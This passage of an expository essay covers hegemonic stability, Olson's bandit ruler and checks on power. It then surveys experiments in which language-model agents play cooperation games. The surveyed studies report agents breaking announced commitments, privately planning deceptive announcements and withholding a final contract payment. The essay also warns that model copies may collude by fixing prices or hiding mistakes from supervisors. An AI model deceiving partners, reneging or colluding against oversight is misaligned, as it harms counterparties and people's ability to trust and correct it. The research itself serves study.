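The coercive hegemon produces the largest total, but the other states get less than a fifth of what they had before. They may still submit, because 36 is more than they would get without patrols. Keohane is right that states need not fear a predatory world government, but a hegemon can do some of the same things on a smaller scale.

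Snidal argues that the theory holds only if the good is public and the other states cannot act together. He expects the second condition to fail often, and uses simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a whole and divide the burden more fairly. The last two rows of the table illustrate this. A leader whose share falls to 45% will pay for only four squadrons by itself. But if a runner-up with 30% pays for one squadron on condition that the leader pays for six, both do better than when the leader acts alone, and the total is higher than under the benevolent hegemon.

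No outside power enforces this deal. The runner-up would gain 16 in one round by not paying for its squadron, and the leader would gain 16.5 by cutting its squadrons from six to three. If either breach permanently returned them to the leader's four squadrons, both would keep the deal as long as the continuation probability was at least about 0.59. Kindleberger's view fits a world in which large states cannot reach or keep such bargains. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* takes a middle position, that a small group of great powers can act jointly as a hegemon, but only with an institution that shapes its members' behavior.

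According to Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, critics have also challenged the theory's premises about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. A country can refuse to trade on good terms with a country that keeps its own market closed, so open trade is not a public good in the way clean air is. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, add that trading states made open trade more public than it had to be by agreeing to extend concessions to all members. The states accepted some free-riding because bargaining separately with every partner would be too burdensome.

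### Institutions that outlast the leader

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American power had helped create the postwar economic order but denied that the order must collapse without it. He summarises the argument in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). Institutions make it easier to agree on rules and monitor them, and they provide information about who is complying. States keep the rules mainly because they expect others to respond in kind and because they value their reputation, so the institution itself need not punish anyone.

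Stone and colleagues model an institution as an investment that speeds up the game, so states discover and answer breaches sooner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if a breach goes unnoticed for an extra round, the cheat collects the payoff of 3 twice, and the continuation probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. An institution that removes the delay can therefore make an agreement self-enforcing between parties who could not otherwise have kept it. Their example is the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, which had no powers of enforcement but helped by making clear what members expected of each other.

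Setting up the institution is another public good. Keohane argues that a hegemon may set up an institution while it is strong, and that other states then have reason to keep the institution because maintaining one is easier than building one. The political scientist Robert Gilpin was more critical of dominant powers, arguing that they build institutions to serve their own interests. Both accounts can be true of the same institution, but if Gilpin is right, rising states will have less reason to preserve the institutions they inherit.

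### What the historical tests found

Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner warned in the 1970s that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner later tested this theory and found evidence against its strongest version. The United States' share of the rich countries' combined output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, then levelled off. Its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from 50% in 1950 to 14% in 1986. World trade nevertheless grew faster than output in every period they examined, and international bank lending grew from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985. Import quotas and similar barriers did spread in the early 1980s, but Webb and Krasner could not tell whether they restricted trade more than the old tariffs had.

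They conclude that the world economy did better than it should have if stability requires a hegemon and the United States had stopped being one. Defenders can answer that the country was still a hegemon, or that the effects of decline take time. But unless they specify a threshold for hegemony and the length of the delay, these answers would protect the theory from almost any evidence. A better defence is that Kindleberger was mainly concerned with crises, and in the debt crisis of the early 1980s the United States still provided emergency loans and kept its market open.

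The evidence on monetary systems is similar. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen finds that the theory helps somewhat to explain the classical gold standard and the early years of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, but that much of the other evidence is hard to reconcile with it. Stone and colleagues describe the tests on trade as mixed and the theory as largely discredited, but they still think the distribution of power matters because it affects the kind of cooperation states choose. In their model, a very strong leader gathers a few states that contribute heavily. As the leader weakens, participation generally widens, but each member contributes less.

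*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) revives a version of the theory with data on about 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. Hegemons sign a disproportionate number of them, and other countries shift their treaty-making towards whichever power is rising. South American countries shifted from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century, and much of the world has shifted from the United States towards China in recent decades. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more, and the treaties tend to come before the trade.

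This is good evidence that powerful states attract agreements, but weaker evidence that they enforce them, since a country may sign simply to join a large market. In the model that Broner and colleagues use, countries trade more easily when their policies are alike, so each country that follows the hegemon gives the others more reason to follow, even without threats. When a rising power adopts policies different from the hegemon's, countries can no longer align with both, and the common system may split into blocs. The number of new treaties has fallen sharply since the early 2000s, by about the same proportion as during the world wars, though this doesn't necessarily mean that countries are abandoning existing treaties.

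In the same model, a hegemon can refuse to trade with countries that do not adopt its policies. Only a medium-sized hegemon benefits from making this threat, because a small one attracts too few followers and a very large one would attract them anyway. The threat can also lead countries to join the bloc even when their losses from unwelcome policies outweigh the gains from extra trade, leaving the world as a whole worse off.

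An agreement that depends on one enforcer can fail when that enforcer loses the means to uphold it or loses interest in doing so. Webb and Krasner describe an example of each. Arab oil exporters tried to impose an embargo in 1967 and failed, but they succeeded in 1973. American leaders had not changed their minds about embargoes, but the United States had become a net importer and had no spare oil to make up the shortage. The fixed exchange rates of the Bretton Woods system ended after the United States changed the rules in August 1971. It was still by far the largest economy, but it no longer found the arrangement worth the trouble.

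### The ruler as a bandit

A power strong enough to make everyone keep their agreements is also strong enough to take what they have. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson asked why people might still prefer one permanent robber to many passing ones. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A *stationary bandit*, who controls a territory and keeps the others out, has a reason to take less, because his victims will then produce something for him to take next year.

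Suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A ruler who wants as much revenue as possible sets the rate at 50%, so they produce 50 and he takes 25. He will also spend 1 on roads or courts if this raises production by at least 2, because he gets half of the increase. He does not need to care about his subjects to do any of this. Hobbes made a similar argument for monarchy, that a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak.

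The subjects keep 25, which is more than roving bandits would leave them but far less than they could produce. Olson argues that a ruling majority will usually tax less than an autocrat, because its members also lose private income when taxes discourage production. With the figures above, a ruling group that earns a quarter of all private income would gain most from a tax rate of about 33%, and one that earns half would not tax to enrich itself.

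The ruler also restrains himself only while he expects to stay in power. If he could seize all his subjects' tools and animals for a one-time gain of 100, leaving nothing to tax later, collecting 25 per period would be better only if his chance of ruling in the next period was at least 0.75. A king who is old, broke or losing a war may therefore act like a roving bandit. Keohane's example is the Habsburg emperors, who repeatedly defaulted on their debts. Subjects can foresee this, so they invest less and hide what they have, which leaves the ruler poorer than he would be if someone could hold him to his promises.

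### Dividing the power

John Locke, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), thought it foolish to submit to an absolute ruler for protection from other people, which he compared to seeking safety from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion. He wanted different people to make the laws and carry them out. Lawmakers would disperse after making a law and have to live under it, and the people could remove a legislature that betrayed their trust. James Madison wrote in 1787 that a government must be able to stop one part of society from invading another's rights, but must also be controlled enough not to turn against society as a whole. In *Federalist* 51, he proposed giving the officials in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that the design would rely on their ambition and not require good rulers.

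Hobbes rejected divided power because he thought it would bring back the state of nature. If king and parliament each hold part of the sovereignty and disagree, no judge stands above them, and they will have to fight. He blamed the English civil war on the belief that king, lords and commons shared the sovereign power. He also thought that limits on a sovereign lead to an infinite regress, because whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign, and someone else would then have to limit him.

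The regress arises only if each controller needs another above it. Branches of government can check each other, as villagers can take turns guarding each other's fields. But this answers Hobbes only if some other group will act when one branch ignores the rest, for example when a president with the army's support refuses to obey a court.

Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), relies on citizens to restrain the ruler. In a simplified version of his model, two groups each have 8, and the ruler can take 3 from either of them. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. When the ruler robs one group, that group wants both to resist, which would leave it with 7 instead of 5. The other group has 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps, so it does nothing. The ruler can therefore rob either group as long as he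 does not rob both at once.

Repetition can change this because, as Basu argued, a group that does not help now will get no help later. Suppose that if the groups' pact breaks down, the ruler will rob one of them at random in every later round. A group that refuses to help then saves 1 now and loses an average of 1.5 per round afterwards, so helping is worthwhile if the continuation probability is at least 0.4. The groups also need to agree on what counts as robbery. Weingast sees this as the main use of a constitution, which sets limits clear enough that people who disagree about much else can recognise when a ruler has broken them.

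A ruler's best reply is to share what he takes from one group with the other. If he gives the other group 1 of the 3 he takes, and it trusts him to keep doing so, it has 9 and no reason to resist. Weingast's historical case shows the risk of trusting him. Under Charles II, the English Tories accepted the Crown's attacks on their Whig opponents. James II then turned on the Tories, and the two parties combined against him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed what a king was forbidden to do. Weingast and the economist Douglass North had argued earlier that these limits made the Crown's promises to lenders more credible. The Crown borrowed at 14% in 1693 and at 3% in 1739, though other changes over that half-century, including better tax collection, must account for some of the fall.

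Madison's other safeguard is in tension with Weingast's. In *Federalist* 10, he argued that in a large and varied republic, a majority that wanted to oppress others would struggle to discover its own strength and act together. Citizens who want to resist their government face the same obstacle. Keohane observes that new democracies rarely succeed at the first attempt. They need groups that trust each other to respect the limits when in power, and they do badly where people divide into permanent factions, such as religious ones. Members of a faction that is always in power have little reason to fear being robbed next.

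Constitutional government also keeps most of what Hobbes asked for, since, as Keohane points out, its checks and elections require a state that already has a monopoly of force in its territory. Judges can order a minister to pay damages because other officials will collect the money, and those officials obey partly because they expect their colleagues to obey too.

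## Do AI agents keep their agreements and contribute?

Researchers have recently run many of the games in the earlier sections with AI agents instead of people. These agents are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. They read the rules of a game and reply with a choice. In most of these experiments, the agents' announcements are cheap talk because nobody enforces them.

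An agent may break its word in such a game to gain an advantage, like Hobbes's second performer, or because it fears that others will break theirs. It may also have lost track of what it agreed to, or never have treated its announcement as a promise. These explanations call for different remedies, and the experiments only partly distinguish between them.

### Announcements the agents did not choose

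Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five:

- *Public goods:* the token game described earlier, with 5 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5.
- *Diner's dilemma:* players split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one.
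- *Volunteer's dilemma:* a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but if nobody volunteers everyone loses 5.
- *El Farol bar:* going to the bar is worth 10 if fewer than half the players go. Otherwise those who go lose 5.
- *Fishing:* each player takes up to 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player.
- *Weakest link:* each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.

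In each scenario, one model was told which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, and then chose its action in private. The other players existed only as announcements. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, asked each model five times and took its most common answer.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. This figure depends heavily on how many actions each game offers, because an agent that ignored its announcement would match it by chance about half the time in the three games with two actions and about a sixth of the time in the three games with six. Such an agent would depart from its announcements in about 67% of scenarios overall. GPT-5-mini departed at about that rate, and most models scored between 54% and 68%, so their announcements had at best a modest influence on what they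 did.

Shi and colleagues also sorted departures from announced actions by who gains from them, assuming that all the other players do what they announced. The models took 72.9% of the chances to gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of the chances to gain at its expense. They infer that most models are more willing to take harmless gains than to free-ride.

The results for individual games suggest a less flattering explanation. Suppose an agent in the weakest-link game has announced 5 and everyone else has announced 4. Keeping its word is worth 2. Dropping to 3 is worth 3 and hurts the others, but dropping to 4 is worth 4 and hurts nobody. A purely self-interested agent would pass up the chance to gain at the group's expense only because the harmless option is worth more. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, where an agent can gain only at the group's expense, the models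 took about three quarters and two thirds of their chances respectively, which is close to the rate for harmless gains.

The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities. But a model has less reason to keep a promise it did not choose, and no sensible player would make some of these promises. For example, an agent that promises an effort of 5 when everyone else has announced 0 loses 10 by keeping its word. Assigning the announcements therefore probably made the models break them more often. The researchers argue that a model that abandons an assigned commitment would probably abandon its own too, and they let agents write their own announcements in a later experiment.

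The instructions probably matter more. The rules of every game gave the agent the goal of maximising its final payout, and an agent that follows this instruction in a single public goods game has to keep all its tokens, whatever it has announced. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B did almost exactly that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an announcement does little to restrain a model told to pursue its own payoff, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do without that instruction.

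Qwen3-30B, a small model, always did what it announced in the public goods game and departed from its announcements in only 29% of scenarios overall. This probably reflects confusion rather than a tendency to keep agreements, because it departed from its announcement every time in the three-player El Farol game, and half of those departures left it worse off.

Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the agents' stated reasoning in 20,428 departures for signs that they knew they were breaking a promise. For most models, it usually found little or no sign. The researchers conclude that the agents were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an agent may have known it was breaking a promise without saying so.

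### Announcements the agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, and then chose its action in private. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

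No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups made up of a single model, Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game but broke 62% in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama broke between 10% and 99%. Across all these groups, agents had privately planned about four in five of their departures from what they announced. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where agents had planned fewer than 5%.

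The set-up may have encouraged planned deception. The planning prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say, which suggests the two could differ. The researchers also showed the agent its plan again before it chose, which made the plan easier to follow. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model arrives at its choice.

Breaking an announcement is also different from defecting. In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2, while Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Both broke nearly all their announcements, but only the Llama agents were cooperating. Claude agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, but they still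 earned 2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish and only stopped promising to order the cheap one.

In the volunteer's dilemma, broken announcements that would be harmless one at a time can add up. If only two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can safely back out, but if both do, nobody volunteers. In the first round, 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents went back on their announcements. Nobody volunteered in any group, so every agent lost 5.

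When the researchers mixed models in the diner's dilemma, Llama did much worse than GPT-5.2 and Claude. A single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it spoke last and had heard everyone else's announcements, which fits this explanation.

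But Llama agents did not treat their own announcements as binding, and in all-Llama groups they rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1 out of 5. The explanation also does not cover the reported payoffs for two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, where the pattern is reversed, with 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT-5.2. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, so the safest conclusion is that anyone combining models from different companies should test that combination.

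Claude and GPT-5.2 earned 2 each when they played the diner's dilemma together. At first, both promised to order the cheap dish but did not. By the fourth round they still weren't cooperating, but they had learned to predict each other. Both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.

### The last payment

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) studied eleven-week contracts between a caterer and a customer. The customer paid in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivered in even-numbered weeks, so the last payment came after the last delivery. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and their basic instructions were to maximise their own utility.

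To test whether the models keep contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and programmed partners. One kind of partner kept the contract until the model broke it and then stopped doing its part, much like a player who uses permanent retaliation. Against this partner, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

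GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as a customer. It typically made every payment except the last, which it withheld once all the goods had arrived, and earned about 6% more than a customer that kept the contract. This is the last-round problem of repeated games. A self-interested caterer would expect this and demand payment before the final delivery, but the programmed caterer did not.

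Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts as a caterer. In one game it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the ingredients, then stopped because it judged that losing the payments would cost less than fulfilling the contract. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with a language model's help, classed about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches as deliberate. Caterers faced spoilage, changing prices and lost deliveries, so some of their failures were probably mistakes or bad luck. But the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the overall result, since the models were just as likely to defect first when a careful caterer could fulfil the contract 95% of the time as when it could do so only 55% of the time.

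The models were much less generous to partners who cheated them. When a partner never performed, they breached in turn in about 90% to 100% of the games where they could. Some were slow to do so. As a caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol waited for a payment before buying anything, while Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it gave up. Overall, the models' behavior resembled that of Hume's sensible knave, who keeps his agreements when a breach would hurt him and breaks them when it is safe.

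Defection fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when Sajja and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the models not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. Most of the extra profit disappeared too. This is encouraging for anyone who controls the prompt and wants an honest agent, but less so for the other party, because a firm that profits from its agent's breaches has a reason to leave the sentence out. If the firm promises to include it, the other party can rely on that promise no more than on any other.

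When the models negotiated contracts for themselves, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. About 15% of these contracts did not benefit both parties, mostly where prices and supplies were very uncertain. Without special prompting, the models never included a clause for what to do if something went wrong. Some breaches may begin with poor bargaining, because a party has a further reason to break a contract that leaves it worse off.

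### Agreements that agents lose track of

An agent can also break an agreement without gaining anything. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents shared a stock of resources, such as wood and stone, that each agent needed for its own private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both made their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for a resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each.

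Agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where they asked for too much and both got nothing, according to labels assigned by a language model. About 190 of the 492 abandoned agreements therefore gained neither agent anything, which is not the result a cheat would aim for. The labels are rough, however, and agreed only moderately well with those of human readers in a check of 40 rounds.

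The researchers found two recurring kinds of breach. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out its purchase without referring to it. In other cases, an agent's partner accepted its plan, but the agent then switched to a purchase that promised it a larger reward. The first looks like forgetting, but the second could be ordinary defection. Yao and colleagues mostly interpret both as failures to carry a commitment from the conversation into the decision, and leave the task of distinguishing these failures from rational defection to later work.

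In one pairing, both agents saw each other's projects before they talked. They then made excessive requests less often, but they abandoned agreements almost as often as before (13.8% of rounds instead of 14.8%). So ignorance of the partner's needs was not the main cause of the broken agreements. If the cause is forgetting, a heavier penalty may do little good, because it can't deter an agent that doesn't remember the agreement. Showing the agent a written record of the agreement when it makes its purchase might work better.

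Despite these failures, talking helped the agents a great deal. When their interests conflicted most, they achieved 63% of the best possible joint reward with conversation and only 18% without it. Hobbes's objection to unenforced agreements applies less to this game, because both agents want to avoid asking for too much and need to know what the other will buy. But like the people in Ostrom's experiments, the agents did better by talking than they would have by ignoring every agreement.

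### Reasoning models and contributions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a version of the human experiment in which people chose between a group with fines and a group without them. Each run had seven copies of the same model and lasted 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of the two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60% and its members shared the result equally. Members of the group with fines could then spend more tokens to reward others (one token for each token spent) or fine them (three for each token spent).

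The prompts gave the agents the rules and the history of play, but didn't tell them to be selfish or to pursue any other goal. The researchers compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or fewer | Decisions to join the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
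| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning does not necessarily make it more cooperative and may make it less so. But the ordinary and reasoning models differ in more than reasoning. The best comparison is between the three versions of o3-mini, which differ only in reasoning effort, and the versions with more effort contributed more.

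Larger contributions did not make o3-mini better off. At high effort it earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Only fines reduce the total number of tokens in this game, so its agents must have lost more by fining one another than they gained from contributing. Most of the ordinary models hardly used fines and gave rewards instead, which only moved tokens between agents. They kept contributing without much threat of punishment.

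These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The later experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence about newer ones, since its public goods game was the five-player token game with a multiplier of 1.5. In that game, each token of average contribution raises the average payoff by 0.5, so the reported payoffs reveal how much the agents gave:

| Average contribution (of 5 tokens) | First round | Second round | Tenth round |
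|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Llama's contributions fell much as people's do, and GPT-5.2 soon contributed almost nothing. Claude's contributions rose steadily from the third round, although its instructions were to maximise its own payout. So not all newer models end up free-riding. However, CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark discussed in the next section, found that recent models defect when no mechanism supports cooperation.

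### What these games can show

Experimenters pay people cash so that the payoffs represent something the players want. A language model has no use for points unless it adopts the goal in its prompt. Haji required that the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma cover everything the parties have at stake, and nobody knows whether these payoff tables do that for a model. An agent that cooperates may have misjudged its payoff, or it may be giving weight to something the table leaves out, such as the honesty its developer trained into it.

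Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in different set-ups. It gave nearly all its tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set it no goal. When Shi and colleagues told it to maximise its payout in a single public goods game, it gave less than it had announced in well over a third of scenarios. The games also differ in other ways, so the instruction may not account for the whole change. But a business that sends an agent to buy supplies will probably give it a similar instruction, so the results are relevant to agents that act for self-interested people. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has goals of its own that it would break agreements to pursue.

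The games are also well known, so a model can repeat a textbook answer without weighing the options. Textbooks explain that keeping one's tokens is the dominant strategy in a public goods game, and one prompt named the El Farol bar. The catering contract is less familiar, and defection remained substantial when Sajja and colleagues retold it as a contract for hotel cleaning or for hosting AI models. The sums in the hosting version were a thousand times larger, though still imaginary. These versions changed only the story and the sums, so they do not show that the result would carry over to a contract with a different structure.

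Many of the experiments also make copies of one model compete with each other. In practice, copies that work for the same developer or customer may share a goal, and agents with the same goal are not in a prisoner's dilemma, as Pettit's prisoners show. The danger is then that they cooperate in harmful ways, such as fixing prices against customers or hiding one another's mistakes from their human supervisors. For such agents, a high score in a cooperation game may be a sign of risk. Yao and colleagues warn that better coordination between agents could make harmful groups more effective and their agreements harder for people to oversee.

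Copies of a model tend to act alike even when each is instructed to pursue its own payoff. This helps when everyone should do the same thing. For example, Claude agents all chose the maximum effort in every round of the weakest-link game. Acting alike is a handicap when the agents need to take different roles. In the El Farol game, the Llama agents almost always stayed at home, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. In the resource game, mixed pairs of models often did better than pairs of copies when interests conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together achieved 80% of the best joint reward, compared with 64% and 68% when each played with a copy of itself.

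Defection rates vary so much between games that another average would add little, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. It would be more useful to measure properties of an agent that might carry over from one situation to another. Researchers could test whether it remembers its commitments during a long task, and whether it keeps them when nobody is watching or when its own principal tells it to cheat. They could also test whether it treats copies of itself differently from strangers. A supplier deciding whether to deliver before the last payment needs to know these things about the customer's agent and cannot learn them from its score in the diner's dilemma.

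## Contracts, mediators and institutions for AI agents

A supplier who cannot tell whether a customer's agent will make its last payment can look for an arrangement in which the agent cannot withhold the payment or gains nothing by withholding it. Both are easier to arrange with software than with people, who cannot let a stranger read their thoughts or irrevocably hand over a decision. A program's owner can publish its code, run exact copies of it, delete one of its options or let another program choose for it.

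Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, compare deleting options to nuclear disarmament, in which each country scraps a few warheads and checks that the other has done the same before scrapping more. The owners of two programs could take turns adding lines of code that rule out hostile actions. They would have to arrange the steps so that neither owner gains by stopping partway, which is not possible in every game.

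### A mediator that acts for those who delegate

A *mediator* is a third party that chooses an action for every player who delegates to it. It announces its plan beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other defects on its own |
|---|---|---|
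| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 |
| **Defect on its own** | 1 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. A player who relies on a promise alone could get 0, but delegating removes that risk because the mediator cooperates only when it controls both moves. The delegation has to be final, because a player who could take back its move after the other had delegated would defect and get 3.

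A player also gains nothing by delegating alone, so if nobody expects anyone else to use the mediator, nobody has a reason to start.

### A contract that moves payoffs

Players can also agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay compensation. If the payment is 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
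| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, and nobody pays anything if both cooperate. The payment moves payoff from the cheat to the victim, so unlike a sovereign's fine, it doesn't reduce the players' combined payoff.

Contracts can also make an exchange worthwhile for both sides when it would otherwise benefit only one. Suppose a player can either take 1 for itself or give up that 1 to provide the other player with 10. If the other player commits to paying 5 in return, both end up with 5. Such a contract requires a means of payment that both players value and can transfer, which they do not always have.

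Both players must accept the contract before it binds them. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can only commit to payments separately, without each other's consent, will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the other's code before it cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

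The simplest cooperative program compares its code with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and Bob gets at most 1. Other theorists had described the same program as early as the 1980s.

This comes close to the transparency Gauthier imagined, but it is very fragile. One extra space in Bob's code makes the two programs defect, even if they would behave identically. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each fund would rather have both give to a shared cause than have each give to its own local one, but the systems can never match exactly because they contain code for different causes.

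Later programs respond to what the other program will do, not to how it is written. Some cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. A simpler one, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and because the last program in the chain cooperates, all the others do too. This also removes a difficulty Mintoff had pointed out, that two constrained maximisers might each wait for the other. A program that always defects gains little from the unconditional cooperation, averaging only 1.02 against Oesterheld's program, compared with 2 for cooperating.

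These results concern short programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet interpret them well enough to prove that the model will keep an agreement. A looser method is to tell agents how similar they are, since an agent that expects its near-copy to choose as it does may prefer to cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports that language models generally cooperate more when told that they are similar. But they respond in much the same way whether the similarity score comes from a meaningful test or is random, which would make them easy to deceive.

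### Six models under four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation, using the same models and games throughout. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each to maximise its own points, and had every combination of models play four dilemmas:

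- *Prisoner's dilemma:* the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- *Public goods:* this is a three-player version of the token game, with a multiplier of 1.5.
- *Traveller's dilemma:* two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices pay each seller that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
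- *Trust game:* one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the results of the last three rounds. In the reputation games, the models changed partners every round. One version showed them their partner's recent record, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. In the mediation and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or contract, all the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

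The researchers put all the payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates):

| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

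Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. The mechanisms made a large difference, even though the models were still told to be selfish. The models explained their choices mostly by referring to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, according to another language model that classified the explanations. Models that broke their word freely in other experiments could therefore cooperate when doing so served the goal in their prompt.

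### What selection does

The last column of the table is calculated without further play. The calculation assumes that users gradually switch to models that earn more, so over 1,000 steps a model becomes more common whenever it does better than average against the current population. This was not calculated for reputation, because changing partners makes it impossible to assign a payoff to each pairing.

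In a single prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so selection removes cooperators. In CoopEval it removed GPT-4o, which left the other models with no cooperator to exploit. Under the contract described above, a cooperator always earns 0.5 more than a defector, so selection removes defectors instead. Under the mediator, agents that delegate earn 2 when they play one another, while agents that refuse and defect always earn 1.

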